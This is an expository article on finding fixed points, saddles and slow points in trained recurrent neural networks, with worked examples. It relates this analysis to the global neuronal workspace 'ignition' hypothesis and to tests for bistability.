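# Fixed-point analysis of trained recurrent neural networks and the search for ignition-like bistability

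## Recurrent networks, attractors and the ignition hypothesis

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple units whose next state depends on both its current state and its input. Feedback connections carry the units' activity back into the network, so an input can still have an effect long after it ends. Engineers use recurrent networks to process sequences and forecast time series. Neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks, hoping the solutions will suggest how brain circuits do similar work. In both cases, it is hard to tell from the trained weights how the network performs its task.

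Fixed-point analysis is a method for working out how a trained recurrent network performs its task. The analyst treats the network as a dynamical system, looks for states where its activity stops or nearly stops changing, and studies its behaviour near them. A handful of such states is often enough to explain how the network holds a memory or switches from one answer to another.

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. In the neuronal version of the theory, this happens through "ignition", a sudden jump to strong, self-sustained and widespread activity. Many modellers describe the jump as a move from one stable state to another. Fixed-point analysis finds stable states, so it might be able to detect something like ignition in an artificial system.

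### The network and its equations

In 2013 Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, set out the method for a standard model called the rate network, in which each unit has a continuous level of activity in place of individual spikes:

dx/dt = −x + J r(x) + B u

Here x lists the activations of the N units. The function r turns each activation into a "firing rate", usually through the tanh curve, which levels off at −1 and +1. J is the matrix of recurrent weights, and its entry J_ik is the strength with which unit k drives unit i. B holds the weights on the input u. The leak term −x makes every activation decay to zero when there is no input or feedback, so the network can retain something after its input ends only if the feedback J r(x) makes up for the leak. Another set of weights maps the firing rates to the output.

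Most recurrent networks in engineering move in discrete steps instead:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t))

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural models, treats the discrete and continuous forms side by side. In the simplest discrete network, F multiplies the old state and the new input by their weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Dividing time into steps of length Δ turns the continuous rate network into a discrete one, x(t+Δ) = x(t) + Δ(−x + J r(x) + B u). The state stays the same exactly when the term in brackets is zero, so both versions have the same fixed points.

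Training starts from random weights. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, use a typical procedure. They average the squared difference between the network's output and the desired output over time and over many inputs, then reduce it by gradient descent on the recurrent, input and output weights. This error has no term for the internal activity x, so two networks with very different internal activity can have equally low error. Any preference for one over the other comes from biases in the training procedure.

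In their best-known example, Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Each of three inputs delivered an occasional pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of its latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. Training altered only the output weights, but the outputs fed back into the network, so its dynamics changed too. The trained network had eight stable states, one for each combination of three bits. The designer of a Hopfield network, an older kind of memory model, writes the stored patterns into the weights, but these states arose through training and the analysts had to find them.

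### Attractors, basins and saddles

The *state* of a network is the values of all its variables at one moment. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) describes it as a point in a *state space*. For the network above, this space has 1,000 dimensions, one per unit. As the network runs, the point traces a *trajectory*.

A *fixed point* is a state that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. In the continuous form this means dx/dt = 0, and in the discrete form F(h, u) = h. Each constant input defines a separate system with its own fixed points. For the three-bit memory, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero, because the pulses were brief and the interesting behaviour came after them. For a network they trained to produce a sine wave whose frequency depended on a steady input, they left the input on, and the fixed points they found did not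 exist without it. Their method also covers *slow points*, which are states that change so little that they act as fixed points on the timescale of the task.

Khona and Fiete define an *attractor* as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point, but an attractor can also be a repeating cycle or a chaotic set. It can also be a continuous line of fixed points, called a *line attractor*, which can hold a graded value such as a running total. The *basin* of an attractor contains every starting state that leads to it. When two attractors coexist under the same input, the system is *bistable*, and its starting state determines which one it reaches.

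A system with two attractors is like a ball rolling slowly downhill, without gathering speed, in a landscape of two valleys separated by a ridge. The ball's position is the state, the two valley floors are the attractors, and the slopes that drain into each floor are its basin. The crest of the ridge is the *separatrix*, the boundary between the basins. A ball balanced exactly on the crest rolls along it to the lowest point, the pass, and stops there, but the slightest push to either side sends it down into that valley. The pass is a *saddle*, a fixed point that is stable in some directions and unstable in others. The relation between saddles and basin boundaries carries over to many dimensions. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) explains that the states that flow into saddles mark out the boundaries between basins.

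The energy landscape does not apply to every recurrent network. Khona and Fiete point out that a rate network has this kind of energy surface when its weights are symmetric, so that unit i drives unit k as strongly as k drives i. Ordinary training does not impose that symmetry, and a network without it can spiral or cycle in ways that a ball rolling downhill could not.

Analysts use the *Jacobian*, the matrix of first derivatives of the update, to tell an attractor from a saddle without a picture. For the rate network its entries are −δ_ij + J_ij r′_j, where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and r′_j is the slope of unit j's firing-rate curve. Close to a fixed point, multiplying a small disturbance by the Jacobian gives approximately the rate at which the disturbance changes. The eigenvectors are patterns of disturbance that evolve independently, and the eigenvalues give their rates. In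 continuous time, a pattern shrinks if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive. In the discrete form, it shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude is less than 1 and grows if it is greater than 1. The fixed point is an attractor if every pattern shrinks, and a saddle if some shrink and others grow.

Sussillo and Barak illustrate this with a system of just two variables:

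dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both rates are zero at (1, ½), (−1, −½) and the origin. At the first two points, both eigenvalues of the Jacobian equal −1, so these are attractors. At the origin, the eigenvalues are about +0.37 and −1.37, so a nearby state moves closer along one direction and drifts away along the other. Which attractor it reaches depends on the side from which it began to drift. The 1,000-unit memory network has the same arrangement on a larger scale, with saddles between its stored memories that have 999 stable directions and one unstable direction.

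### The ignition hypothesis

Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in the 1980s as a psychological theory. In 1998, Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues proposed a neural version, in which neurons with long axons link distant brain areas, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues review this version in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (2020) and define ignition as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation" of the workspace neurons that code for the current conscious content, while the other workspace neurons are silent or inhibited.

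The ignition hypothesis is about *conscious access*, in which information becomes available to memory, report and action. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, the subjective experience itself. Some of the theory's proponents suspect that experience is nothing more than global availability, but the ignition hypothesis could be true even if they are wrong.

The central prediction of the ignition hypothesis concerns stimuli near the threshold of detection. The early sensory response should grow smoothly with the strength of the stimulus, whether or not the person notices it. In the late response, the same stimulus should instead sometimes produce brief, local activity that fades, and sometimes activity that spreads across many areas and sustains itself. Dehaene's (2026) lecture course at the Collège de France, *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes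 cérébraux*, still lists this all-or-none response among the theory's main predictions.

Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, showed ignition-like bistability in a simulation of spiking neurons arranged in four levels of cortex. They presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times. A first wave of activity travelled up the hierarchy on most trials. A second wave was either missing or intense and prolonged, and firing rates in that period fell into two separate clusters. The second wave disappeared when they disabled the connections running back down the hierarchy, which indicates that ignition in this model depends on recurrence.

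Evidence also comes from people. In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) recorded electrical brain activity while volunteers heard vowels buried in noise. Starting about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound, the same vowel led to sustained activity on some trials and not on others, even when the listeners had no task to perform on the sounds. Sergent and colleagues also cautioned that earlier studies that relied on averages may have confused a true jump with a response that rises steeply but smoothly with the stimulus, because both can give the same average.

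A bistable system is an obvious explanation for all this. Its outcome is all-or-none, and its activity can outlast the stimulus because the high state sustains itself. *Cortical ignition dynamics is tightly linked to the core organisation*, a study of a whole-brain model, defines ignition as the switch from a low-firing to a high-firing state.

Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) worked out the mechanism in *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, using a 40-area model of the macaque cortex. In this model, "hit" and "miss" trials with the same stimulus differ only in random noise. To see why the outcomes diverge, they reduced the model to a single area. At rest, this area has stable states with excitation near 0 and 0.5, and an unstable state at about 0.2. A stimulus temporarily removes the low state and the unstable one. Such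 a change in the number or stability of attractors is called a *bifurcation*. Activity then starts climbing towards the high state, faster on some trials than on others because of the noise. When the stimulus ends, the original three states return, and activity continues to the high state if it has already passed the unstable one, or otherwise falls back to the low state. With settings that removed bistability from the full model, even a strong stimulus produced only a temporary response.

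The explanation fits well, but other interpretations remain possible. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, the ignited state usually lasted only 200 to 300 milliseconds before neuronal fatigue ended it, and it became more or less permanent only when the modellers removed that fatigue. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) presents ignition as the threshold-like opening of a route for access, and a steep threshold does not require a second stable state. It is also unsettled whether awareness is always all-or-none. In *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, an experiment from August 2026, people's awareness of a scene became more graded when they were also doing a demanding task, although the experimenters do not regard the result as decisive.

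### Two questions about artificial networks

A bistable switch found in a trained network is hard to interpret without knowing which attractor structures training reliably produces. If nearly every network that learns to store a bit acquires a switch, then a switch is ordinary and only weak evidence of anything like a workspace. Qian and Pehlevan found that standard training favours solutions built on fixed points. They also found that networks trained with an added penalty, which pushed their activity away from that of a standard network, could perform the same tasks without using fixed-point attractors to store the relevant information. Good performance on a memory task therefore does not prove that the network relies on a stable state.

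A search for fixed points might show whether an AI system has ignition-like dynamics. Dehaene regards conscious access as a form of information processing that machines could implement, and researchers have already begun to look for such dynamics. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues of ignition-like, all-or-none transitions inside a current model. Those transitions occur across the layers of a single pass, with depth standing in for time. A signal that passes through each layer once has no chance to settle into a stable state, so the question of bistability makes better sense for recurrent networks and for *looped models*, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to their internal state before they answer.

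*The Ignition Index* (2026), which proposes a numerical measure of ignition in language models, treats a high score as a possible sign that information is globally available, but not as evidence for or against subjective experience. The same limit would apply to finding a pair of stable states in a trained recurrent network.

Artificial networks suit this kind of investigation far better than brains do. Neuroscientists can record activity much more easily than they can measure synaptic weights, and as Khona and Fiete note, they can never fully isolate a brain circuit from the rest of the brain and the outside world. In an artificial network, the experimenter can read every weight, so they know the update rule exactly and can compute the Jacobian at any state. They can also hold the input constant indefinitely and set every unit to a chosen value, so they can place the network right beside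 a saddle and see which way it moves. Dehaene and Changeux used this control to restart their simulation repeatedly from an identical state, adding a competing stimulus at a different time in each run.

Even with full access to a network, the important states are not easy to find. Running the network usually brings it to an attractor, but almost every trajectory that approaches a saddle eventually moves away, so finding saddles requires a deliberate search.

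## How fixed points and slow points are found in a trained network

Running a network's dynamics backwards swaps the stable and unstable directions at each fixed point. A point that is unstable in every direction becomes an attractor, but a saddle remains a saddle, so this does not lead to the saddles either. Sussillo and Barak therefore searched with a different kind of motion through state space that can settle at any fixed point, whatever its stability.

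Write the continuous network as dx/dt = F(x), with the input held constant. F(x) lists the rates of change of all N units, and Sussillo and Barak combine them into one number:

q(x) = ½|F(x)|² = ½(F₁² + F₂² + … + F_N²)

The function q is half the squared speed of the state, the same formula as the kinetic energy of an object with unit mass. It is never negative, and it equals zero only at a fixed point, so fixed points can be found by minimising q with standard numerical software. In the discrete form, where F(h, u) is the next state, q is half the squared length of a single step: q(h) = ½|F(h, u) − h|².

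### Why minimising q can reach a saddle

The search moves the state in the direction that reduces q fastest, which is opposite to the gradient. The gradient's entries are

∂q/∂x_i = Σ_k F_k ∂F_k/∂x_i

or, in matrix form, JᵀF, where J now stands for the Jacobian and Jᵀ for its transpose. Close to a fixed point, a small displacement δ produces a rate of change of about Jδ, so q is approximately ½|Jδ|². Squaring removes the signs. Whether the network would amplify the displacement or shrink it, q rises in every direction from the fixed point (unless J has an eigenvalue of zero), so a saddle of the network is the bottom of a bowl in q.

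The two-variable system from the previous section has attractors at (1, ½) and (−1, −½) and a saddle at the origin. From (0.2, 0.1), the system's own dynamics lead to the attractor at (1, ½), but gradient descent on q leads to the saddle.

Faster algorithms also use the matrix of second derivatives of q, which describes its curvature. This matrix is JᵀJ plus a second term, the sum of each rate F_k times its own second derivatives. Sussillo and Barak dropped the second term, which is known as the Gauss-Newton approximation. This avoids computing the second derivatives of every unit's rate, and it is exact at a fixed point, where every F_k is zero.

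A search can also stop somewhere that is not a fixed point. The gradient JᵀF vanishes in three situations:

1. F is zero, so the state is a fixed point and q has its lowest possible value.
2. Every entry of the Jacobian is zero.
3. F is not zero, but multiplying it by Jᵀ gives zero.

It is very hard for every entry of a large Jacobian to be zero at once, so Sussillo and Barak expect most local minima in recurrent networks to be of the third kind. The state is still moving at such a point, but no small displacement would slow it down. The Jacobian must also have a zero eigenvalue there, which helps an analyst recognise these points.

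### The search step by step

The analyst first runs the trained network on its task and records its states, then starts a search from each state in a random sample of them. The analyst needs many searches because q usually has many minima and each search finds only one. Starting from states that the network visits also keeps the search in the part of state space that matters for the task. For the three-bit memory, Sussillo and Barak used 600 starting states from runs that covered every transition between memories.

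The optimiser then lowers q from each start until a stopping rule is met, which for the memory network was a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰. Sussillo and Barak called a point fixed if its final q was about as small as the tolerance. If the optimiser converged at a clearly larger value, they called the point a *ghost*, a local minimum of speed that is not a fixed point. To collect slow points more generally, they chose a cutoff and stopped each search as soon as q fell below it, even if the state had not reached a minimum.

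Many searches end at the same place, so the next step is to remove duplicates. The 600 searches on the memory network produced 26 distinct fixed points.

Finally, the analyst computes the Jacobian at each remaining point and classifies the point by its eigenvalues, using their real parts in continuous time and their magnitudes in discrete time. If a simulation advances a continuous network in steps of length Δ, an eigenvalue λ becomes 1 + Δλ. With Δ = 0.1, the saddle's eigenvalues of +0.37 and −1.37 become about 1.04 and 0.86, so the saddle has one unstable and one stable direction by either test.

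The two tests can disagree about oscillations. An eigenvalue of −0.01 + i describes a slowly decaying oscillation in continuous time. With Δ = 0.1 it becomes 0.999 + 0.1i, whose magnitude is about 1.004, so the oscillation grows in the simulation. The analysis must therefore use the Jacobian of the network as it actually runs.

The eigenvalues also give timescales. In discrete time, a disturbance with eigenvalue μ shrinks to about 37% of its size after −1/ln|μ| steps, which is roughly 100 steps for μ = 0.99.

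If no eigenvalue lies exactly on the border between growth and decay, the full network behaves near a fixed point in qualitatively the same way as its linear approximation, so the approximation can be used to classify the point. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) cite the Hartman-Grobman theorem for this result in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*. The theorem gives no such guarantee when an eigenvalue is on the border. Smith and colleagues say this has not seemed to be a major problem in practice, but a point with a borderline eigenvalue needs more checking than a clear attractor or saddle.

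### Slow points and ghosts

At a slow point x*, the state drifts even without a disturbance. The rate of change after a small displacement δ is approximately

F(x*) + Jδ + (terms in δ²)

The linear part Jδ is informative only if it is larger than both of its neighbours. Sussillo and Barak express this as two inequalities:

|Jδ| > |F(x*)|
|Jδ| > |½ δF″(x*)δ|

Here F″ stands for the second derivatives. The linear description applies only when the displacement is large enough for its effect to exceed the drift and small enough for curvature not to matter. Around a slow point, these limits leave a ring-shaped region, or no region if the drift is too fast. The lower limit disappears at a true fixed point because the drift there is zero.

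Sussillo and Barak illustrate ghosts with another system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)
dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

The second rate is zero when x₁ = x₂. Setting the first rate to zero as well gives (x₁ − ½)² = −a. At a = −0.3 there are two solutions, an attractor near (1.05, 1.05) and a saddle near (−0.05, −0.05). As a rises, the two points approach each other, and at a = 0 they merge at (½, ½). For any positive a the equation has no real solution, so the system has no fixed point.

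At a = 0.3, q still has a local minimum at (0.5, 0.65). Both rates there are −0.15, so q = ½(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.0225, or a²/4. The Jacobian is

−1  1
 1  −1

and its eigenvalues are 0, for displacements along (1, 1), and −2, for displacements along (1, −1). (Sussillo and Barak's preprint gives the second as −√2, which is a slip.) The drift points along the direction with eigenvalue zero, so this is the third way for the gradient of q to vanish. Nearby states collapse quickly onto a narrow channel and then move slowly along it. The two inequalities hold for displacements across the channel of between about 0.11 and 4. They fail for displacements along it, where the motion comes from the drift and the curvature.

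When a is small, the state takes about 2π/√a units of time to pass through the channel, or roughly 63 units for a = 0.01 and 630 for a = 0.0001. If a task lasts only 50 units, a network could use the ghost at a = 0.0001 as a memory and perform about as well as one with a real attractor. Sussillo and Barak note that few realistic tasks need infinite memory, and that noise can make a very slow point indistinguishable from a fixed one.

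In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) searched for slow points whether or not they were local minima of q. They started from 10,000 states that their network had visited while classifying reviews as positive or negative, and used the first inequality directly as the selection criterion, looking for points where the drift was much smaller than the linear term.

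### The input has to stay fixed

A network's fixed points depend on the constant input it receives, so the analyst has to choose that input before searching. Sussillo and Barak, for example, trained a network of 200 units to generate sine waves at 51 frequencies, evenly spaced between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per unit of time. A constant input set the frequency. While the network generated a wave, its state travelled round a closed loop and never came close to stopping.

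Sussillo and Barak searched from states on each loop, with the input for that loop's frequency switched on, and found a fixed point in the middle of every loop. The four slowest loops also had a second fixed point outside them. Each central point had 198 stable directions and two unstable ones. The unstable pair had complex eigenvalues α ± iω with positive α, so a nearby state spirals outwards at ω radians per unit of time. The values of ω closely matched the 51 target frequencies.

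Surprisingly, a linear approximation worked so far from the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak checked it and found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term for all 51 loops. A search with the input set to zero would have described a different system from the one that generated the waves.

Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks on a similar task in which a short pulse selected the rhythm and the input then returned to zero. Zero was therefore the right input for the fixed-point search, and fixed points for different rhythms could coexist in the same system. In one network they found an unstable fixed point for each of the two fastest rhythms. The eigenvalues predicted oscillations at 27.7 and 34.4 Hz, and the network oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz when run. The fixed-point analysis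 covers only this one of their 20 networks, which they chose because the same units carried both rhythms.

Some tasks combine steady and changing inputs. Smith and colleagues trained a network to add up one of two noisy signals, with a constant context input indicating which one. For the analysis, they set the noisy signals to zero and left the context input on. Each context had its own line of fixed points, and the two lines never existed together. Pooling the fixed points from both contexts would wrongly suggest that they did.

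A changing input can still enter the linear approximation as a series of kicks. In discrete time,

h(t) − h* ≈ J_rec (h(t−1) − h*) + J_inp (u(t) − u*)

where u* is the constant input used in the search. The recurrent Jacobian J_rec describes how an existing displacement evolves, and the input Jacobian J_inp describes how a new input displaces the state. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used u* = 0 and treated each word of a review as a kick. This worked for words like "good" and "bad", but "not" pushed the state to a region where the input Jacobian was different, so that the network responded differently to the next words. To explain this they had to compute the input Jacobian away from the fixed points as well.

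*Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) searched for fixed points with and without the injected noise, and measured how far the noise shifted the resulting output. In some current AI models, the fixed point moves as the model runs. The image classifier in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), for example, updates its memory at every step, which moves the fixed point, and the state follows one update behind.

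### Toolboxes and tolerances

Matthew Golub and David Sussillo published FixedPointFinder, a toolbox for this analysis, in 2018. They wrote it for TensorFlow, and it now also supports PyTorch. According to the documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* page, the toolbox accepts any differentiable function that turns an input and a previous state into a new state. The user supplies the starting states and either one constant input for all of them or a separate one for each. The toolbox returns the points it finds and their Jacobians. The included example trains a 16-unit network on the three-bit memory task and recovers eight stable points with saddles between them. Earlier versions had a test suite that ran the search on networks with known fixed points, but software upgrades in 2022–2023 broke it, according to the documentation.

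Other toolboxes follow the same pattern. The documentation of BrainPy, a library for brain modelling, lists four steps: minimise q, discard points above a threshold, remove duplicates, and exclude outliers far from the rest. rnntoolkit, a PyTorch package with a similar interface, has these default settings:

- It aims for q below 10⁻¹² and allows at most 5,000 iterations.
- It treats points as duplicates if they agree to within 0.001.
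- It discards points that are unusually far from the starting states.

Its code also stops when q has almost stopped improving or the iterations run out, and it keeps points that missed the target. Some of the "fixed points" it returns may therefore be ghosts or the endpoints of unfinished searches, so the user has to check q for each one. The duplicate rule can also hide a fixed point, because a saddle and an attractor that are about to merge can be less than 0.001 apart, and the software would then report them as one point.

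Recent papers differ in what they accept as a fixed point. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which studies networks that classify text, and *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for inferring a network's weights from recorded activity, also use the term for very slow points. Yamaguti and Nakamura accepted points with q below 10⁻¹⁰, although the ones they found had values as low as 10⁻¹⁸. The researchers in the noise study stopped their noise-free searches at 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ and their searches with noise at about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵.

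These numbers are not directly comparable, because some papers leave out the factor of ½ and the sum in q grows with the number of units. In a discrete simulation, q also depends on the step length. Halving Δ halves the distance covered in each step and divides q by four, although the underlying system has not changed. A threshold is easier to interpret when converted into a distance. At q = 10⁻¹² the state moves about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per step, so at that speed it would cover only about 0.0014 in 1,000 steps. At q = 10⁻⁴ it would cover about 14, which in most networks is much too far for the state to hold a memory.

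One way around this is to compare a point's speed with the network's normal speed. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports searches started from 1,000 states the network visited during normal behaviour, and counts a point as fixed if its speed is orders of magnitude below normal. Another way is to rank the candidates. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), a study of working memory and schizophrenia, the researchers took about 1,000 candidates from each of two memory periods and kept the 100 slowest from each. The cutoffs averaged about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Ranking this way always produces 100 points, even if the network has no meaningfully slow region.

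The choice of threshold matters a great deal when testing whether a network is bistable. In the ghost example with a = 0.00001, the minimum of q is 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, an analyst would accept this minimum as a fixed point, although the system has none. The state would stay in the channel for about 2,000 units of time, so a short simulation would not reveal the mistake. An eigenvalue close to 0 (or close to 1 in discrete time) is a warning sign. The analyst can then tighten the tolerance, or hold the input constant and run the network for much longer than the task lasts.

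### Training a network together with its linear approximation

Smith and colleagues identify three drawbacks of the standard method. It needs a separate search after training. It produces a list of fixed points but does not determine which one best describes the network at a given state. And when the linear approximations are used to simulate the network over many steps, errors build up until the simulated path diverges from the real one.

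An alternative, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, learns the linear approximation during training. At each step, a second, smaller network (the "expansion network") estimates a fixed point near the current state, and a linear system uses the Jacobian at that point to compute the next state. The training loss combines four terms: the original network's error on the task, the linear system's error on the task, the distance between their states, and how far each estimated point is from being fixed. The last term is essentially q summed over time, and it had the largest weight in the experiments.

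The linear system could simulate whole trials, and Smith and colleagues report that its error was much lower than the standard method's, even though the standard method restarted from the network's true state at every step. However, the extra terms in the loss also change the network, so the comparison is not only between two ways of describing the same network. On the three-bit memory task, ordinary training produced stable points with saddles between them. Joint training produced eight marginally stable points, with eigenvalues very close to 1, and marginally stable slow points between them. The same happened when joint training started from the weights of an ordinarily trained network. On the task with two noisy signals, joint training left the arrangement of fixed points largely unchanged.

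Joint training is therefore useful for building a network that is easier to analyse. Finding out whether an existing network has two stable states with a saddle between them still requires searching with the weights fixed, because joint training can remove the saddle.

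## Bistable switches and the boundary between two stable states

Bistability means that two attractors coexist under the same constant input. A saddle is not an attractor, because the states that flow into it form a surface with no volume.

If the input keeps changing, the network may have no fixed point. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) therefore looks for attracting trajectories instead of attracting states. In one example, the network alternates erratically between two update rules, each with its own saddle. Two trajectories attract nearby states, and the boundary between their basins moves at every step. A third trajectory stays on this boundary but attracts only the states exactly on it, so it doesn't count as attracting, for the same reason that a saddle doesn't.

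A direct test for bistability is to start the network from two different states, hold the same constant input on until it settles, and compare the final states. If they differ, the network is bistable. If they match, it may still be bistable, because both starting states could have been in the same basin.

### One unit that excites itself

The smallest switch is a single unit with a connection to itself:

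dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x) + I

Here w is the weight of the connection and I is the input. Time is in units of the leak's time constant, which is how long the activity would take to fall to 37% of its starting value without feedback or input.

With w = 2 and I = 0, the fixed points satisfy x = 2 tanh(x), which has three solutions: 0, 1.915 and −1.915. The Jacobian of a one-unit system is a single number, −1 + w(1 − tanh²x). At 0 it equals +1, so small disturbances grow. At ±1.915, tanh(x) is ±0.9575 and the Jacobian is −0.83, so small disturbances die away. The unit can therefore store one bit, and the boundary between its two basins of attraction is the point 0.

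A positive input pushes the lower stable state and the unstable state towards each other. They meet where the Jacobian is zero, which requires tanh²x = ½ and so x = −0.881. The input at which this happens is

I = x − 2 tanh(x) = −0.881 + 1.414 = 0.533

For any larger input, only the upper state exists. By symmetry, the upper state disappears when I falls below −0.533.

The result is hysteresis. If I rises very slowly from −1, the activity rises gradually to −0.88, then jumps to about 2.5 when I passes 0.533. If I then falls, the unit stays in the upper state until I passes −0.533. Between these two inputs, the state depends on the unit's history as well as on I.

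The same calculation works for any w above 1 and gives limits of

±[√(w(w − 1)) − artanh √((w − 1)/w)]

In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) derive this curve for a discrete-time unit, whose stable states appear and vanish at the same inputs. The input limits of the bistable range are ±0.02 for w = 1.1, ±0.21 for w = 1.5 and ±1.30 for w = 3. The range shrinks to zero at w = 1.

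A brief pulse can also flip the unit. If the unit starts in the lower state, the pulse has to carry x past 0 before it ends, because 0 is the boundary once the input is gone. For a pulse of amplitude 1 this takes

T = ∫ dx / (1 − x + 2 tanh x), from x = −1.915 to x = 0

which comes to about 3.1 time constants. After a pulse of 3.0 the unit falls back, and after one of 3.2 it goes on to the upper state. A pulse of amplitude 2 needs only 1.2 time constants, but one of amplitude 0.6 needs about 11.8, because the unit must crawl through the ghost of the lower state. A pulse below 0.533 never flips the unit, however long it lasts. This is quite different from a perfect integrator, for which only the product of amplitude and duration would matter.

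The unit also takes longest to settle when a pulse leaves it close to the boundary. Near 0, its distance from the boundary grows by a factor of e in each time constant, so starting ten times closer adds about 2.3 time constants to the settling time. Slow settling is a useful sign that a boundary is nearby.

### A steep response from a single stable state

When w = 0.9, the Jacobian, −1 + 0.9(1 − tanh²x), is at most −0.1, so the right-hand side of the equation always decreases as x increases and crosses zero exactly once. The unit therefore has exactly one fixed point, which is stable, for every input. It shows no hysteresis if the input changes slowly enough.

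Even so, the unit can look much like a switch. For small inputs the equation reduces to 0.1x ≈ I, so the settled activity is about ten times the input. Larger inputs soon saturate the tanh curve, so a graph of output against input is low on one side, high on the other and steep in between.

The distribution of outputs can be just as misleading. Suppose that the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, that the unit settles after each one, and that the experimenter records y = tanh(x). At the fixed point, I = artanh(y) − 0.9y, so the density of y is proportional to

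exp(−I²/0.18) × (1/(1 − y²) − 0.9)

The second factor accounts for how the unit stretches or compresses the range of inputs. At y = 0, the density is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. At y = 0.75, the input is 0.298 and the density is 0.61 × 1.39 = 0.85, about 8.5 times as high. Outputs near zero are therefore rare, even though inputs near zero are the most common. A histogram of y has two tall peaks with a deep trough between them, although the unit never has more than one stable state.

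Neither two peaks nor a steep curve proves bistability. Presenting the same stimulus every time does not fully solve the problem, because slow fluctuations inside the system can have the same effect as a varying input.

The direct test, which holds I at 0.3 and varies the starting state, distinguishes the two units. The unit with w = 0.9 always ends at 0.98, while the unit with w = 2 ends at −1.52 or 2.26, depending on where it starts.

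### The saddles of the three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network has the same structure in 1,000 dimensions. Of its 26 fixed points, eight are the stored memories, 16 are saddles with one unstable direction, and two have four unstable directions each.

The eight memories correspond to the corners of a cube whose edges connect memories that differ in one bit. A cube has only 12 edges, so the network has more saddles than the task seems to need. Sussillo and Barak note that two attractors can have more than one saddle between them, unlike in hand-designed memory networks, which have no redundant saddles. The two points with four unstable directions had no obvious use, and trajectories from each led to three memories. These results come from one network, so they don't show how reliably training produces this arrangement.

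Sussillo and Barak tested whether the network passes near the saddle between two attractors when it switches, since the saddle's existence alone does not prove this. They studied one transition, from the memory (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1), raising the amplitude of the relevant input pulse from 0 to 1 in small increments and tracking the network's state during and after each pulse. As the amplitude increased, the trajectories came closer to the saddle but still returned to the old memory, until a large enough pulse carried the state past the saddle and it settled at the new memory.

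This experiment is more convincing than the list of fixed points because it connects the saddle to the network's behavior. It corresponds to varying the pulse in the one-unit system, but the boundary in the large network is a 999-dimensional surface. The saddle is one point on that surface, and a different push could cross the surface somewhere else.

### Locating the rest of the boundary

The function q, which the fixed-point search minimises, is zero at the saddle but not along the rest of the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, look for a different function, ψ, that is zero on the whole boundary. They require it to grow at a constant rate λ > 0 along every trajectory:

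ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0)) e^(λt)

A state takes longer to settle the closer it starts to the boundary, so a quantity that measures its progress towards an attractor should fall to zero there. For the system dx/dt = x − x³, which has attractors at ±1 and a boundary at 0, one solution with λ = 1 is ψ = x/√|1 − x²|. This function is zero at the boundary, and its magnitude grows without limit towards either attractor.

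For larger systems, Dabholkar and Barak train a second neural network to approximate ψ. The equation also has unwanted solutions, including some that are zero throughout a basin. They therefore add a penalty that pushes the average of ψ towards zero, which encourages ψ to be positive in one basin and negative in the other.

Their largest trained example was a 64-unit network that stored one bit. They first found one boundary point by bisection. They took a state on the line between the two attractors, ran the network to see which attractor it reached, and repeated this on the half of the line where the outcome changed. They then trained ψ on states scattered around that point. To check the result, they drew many curved paths from one attractor to the other and ran the network from 100 points along each. The places where the outcome changed closely matched the zeros of ψ.

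Dabholkar and Barak found that the shortest push across the boundary usually doesn't point straight towards the other attractor. In a three-unit network with four memories, a push aimed at the boundary changed the memory, while a push of the same size aimed at the desired attractor failed. An experimenter who only pushes the state straight towards the other attractor could therefore overestimate how robust a memory is.

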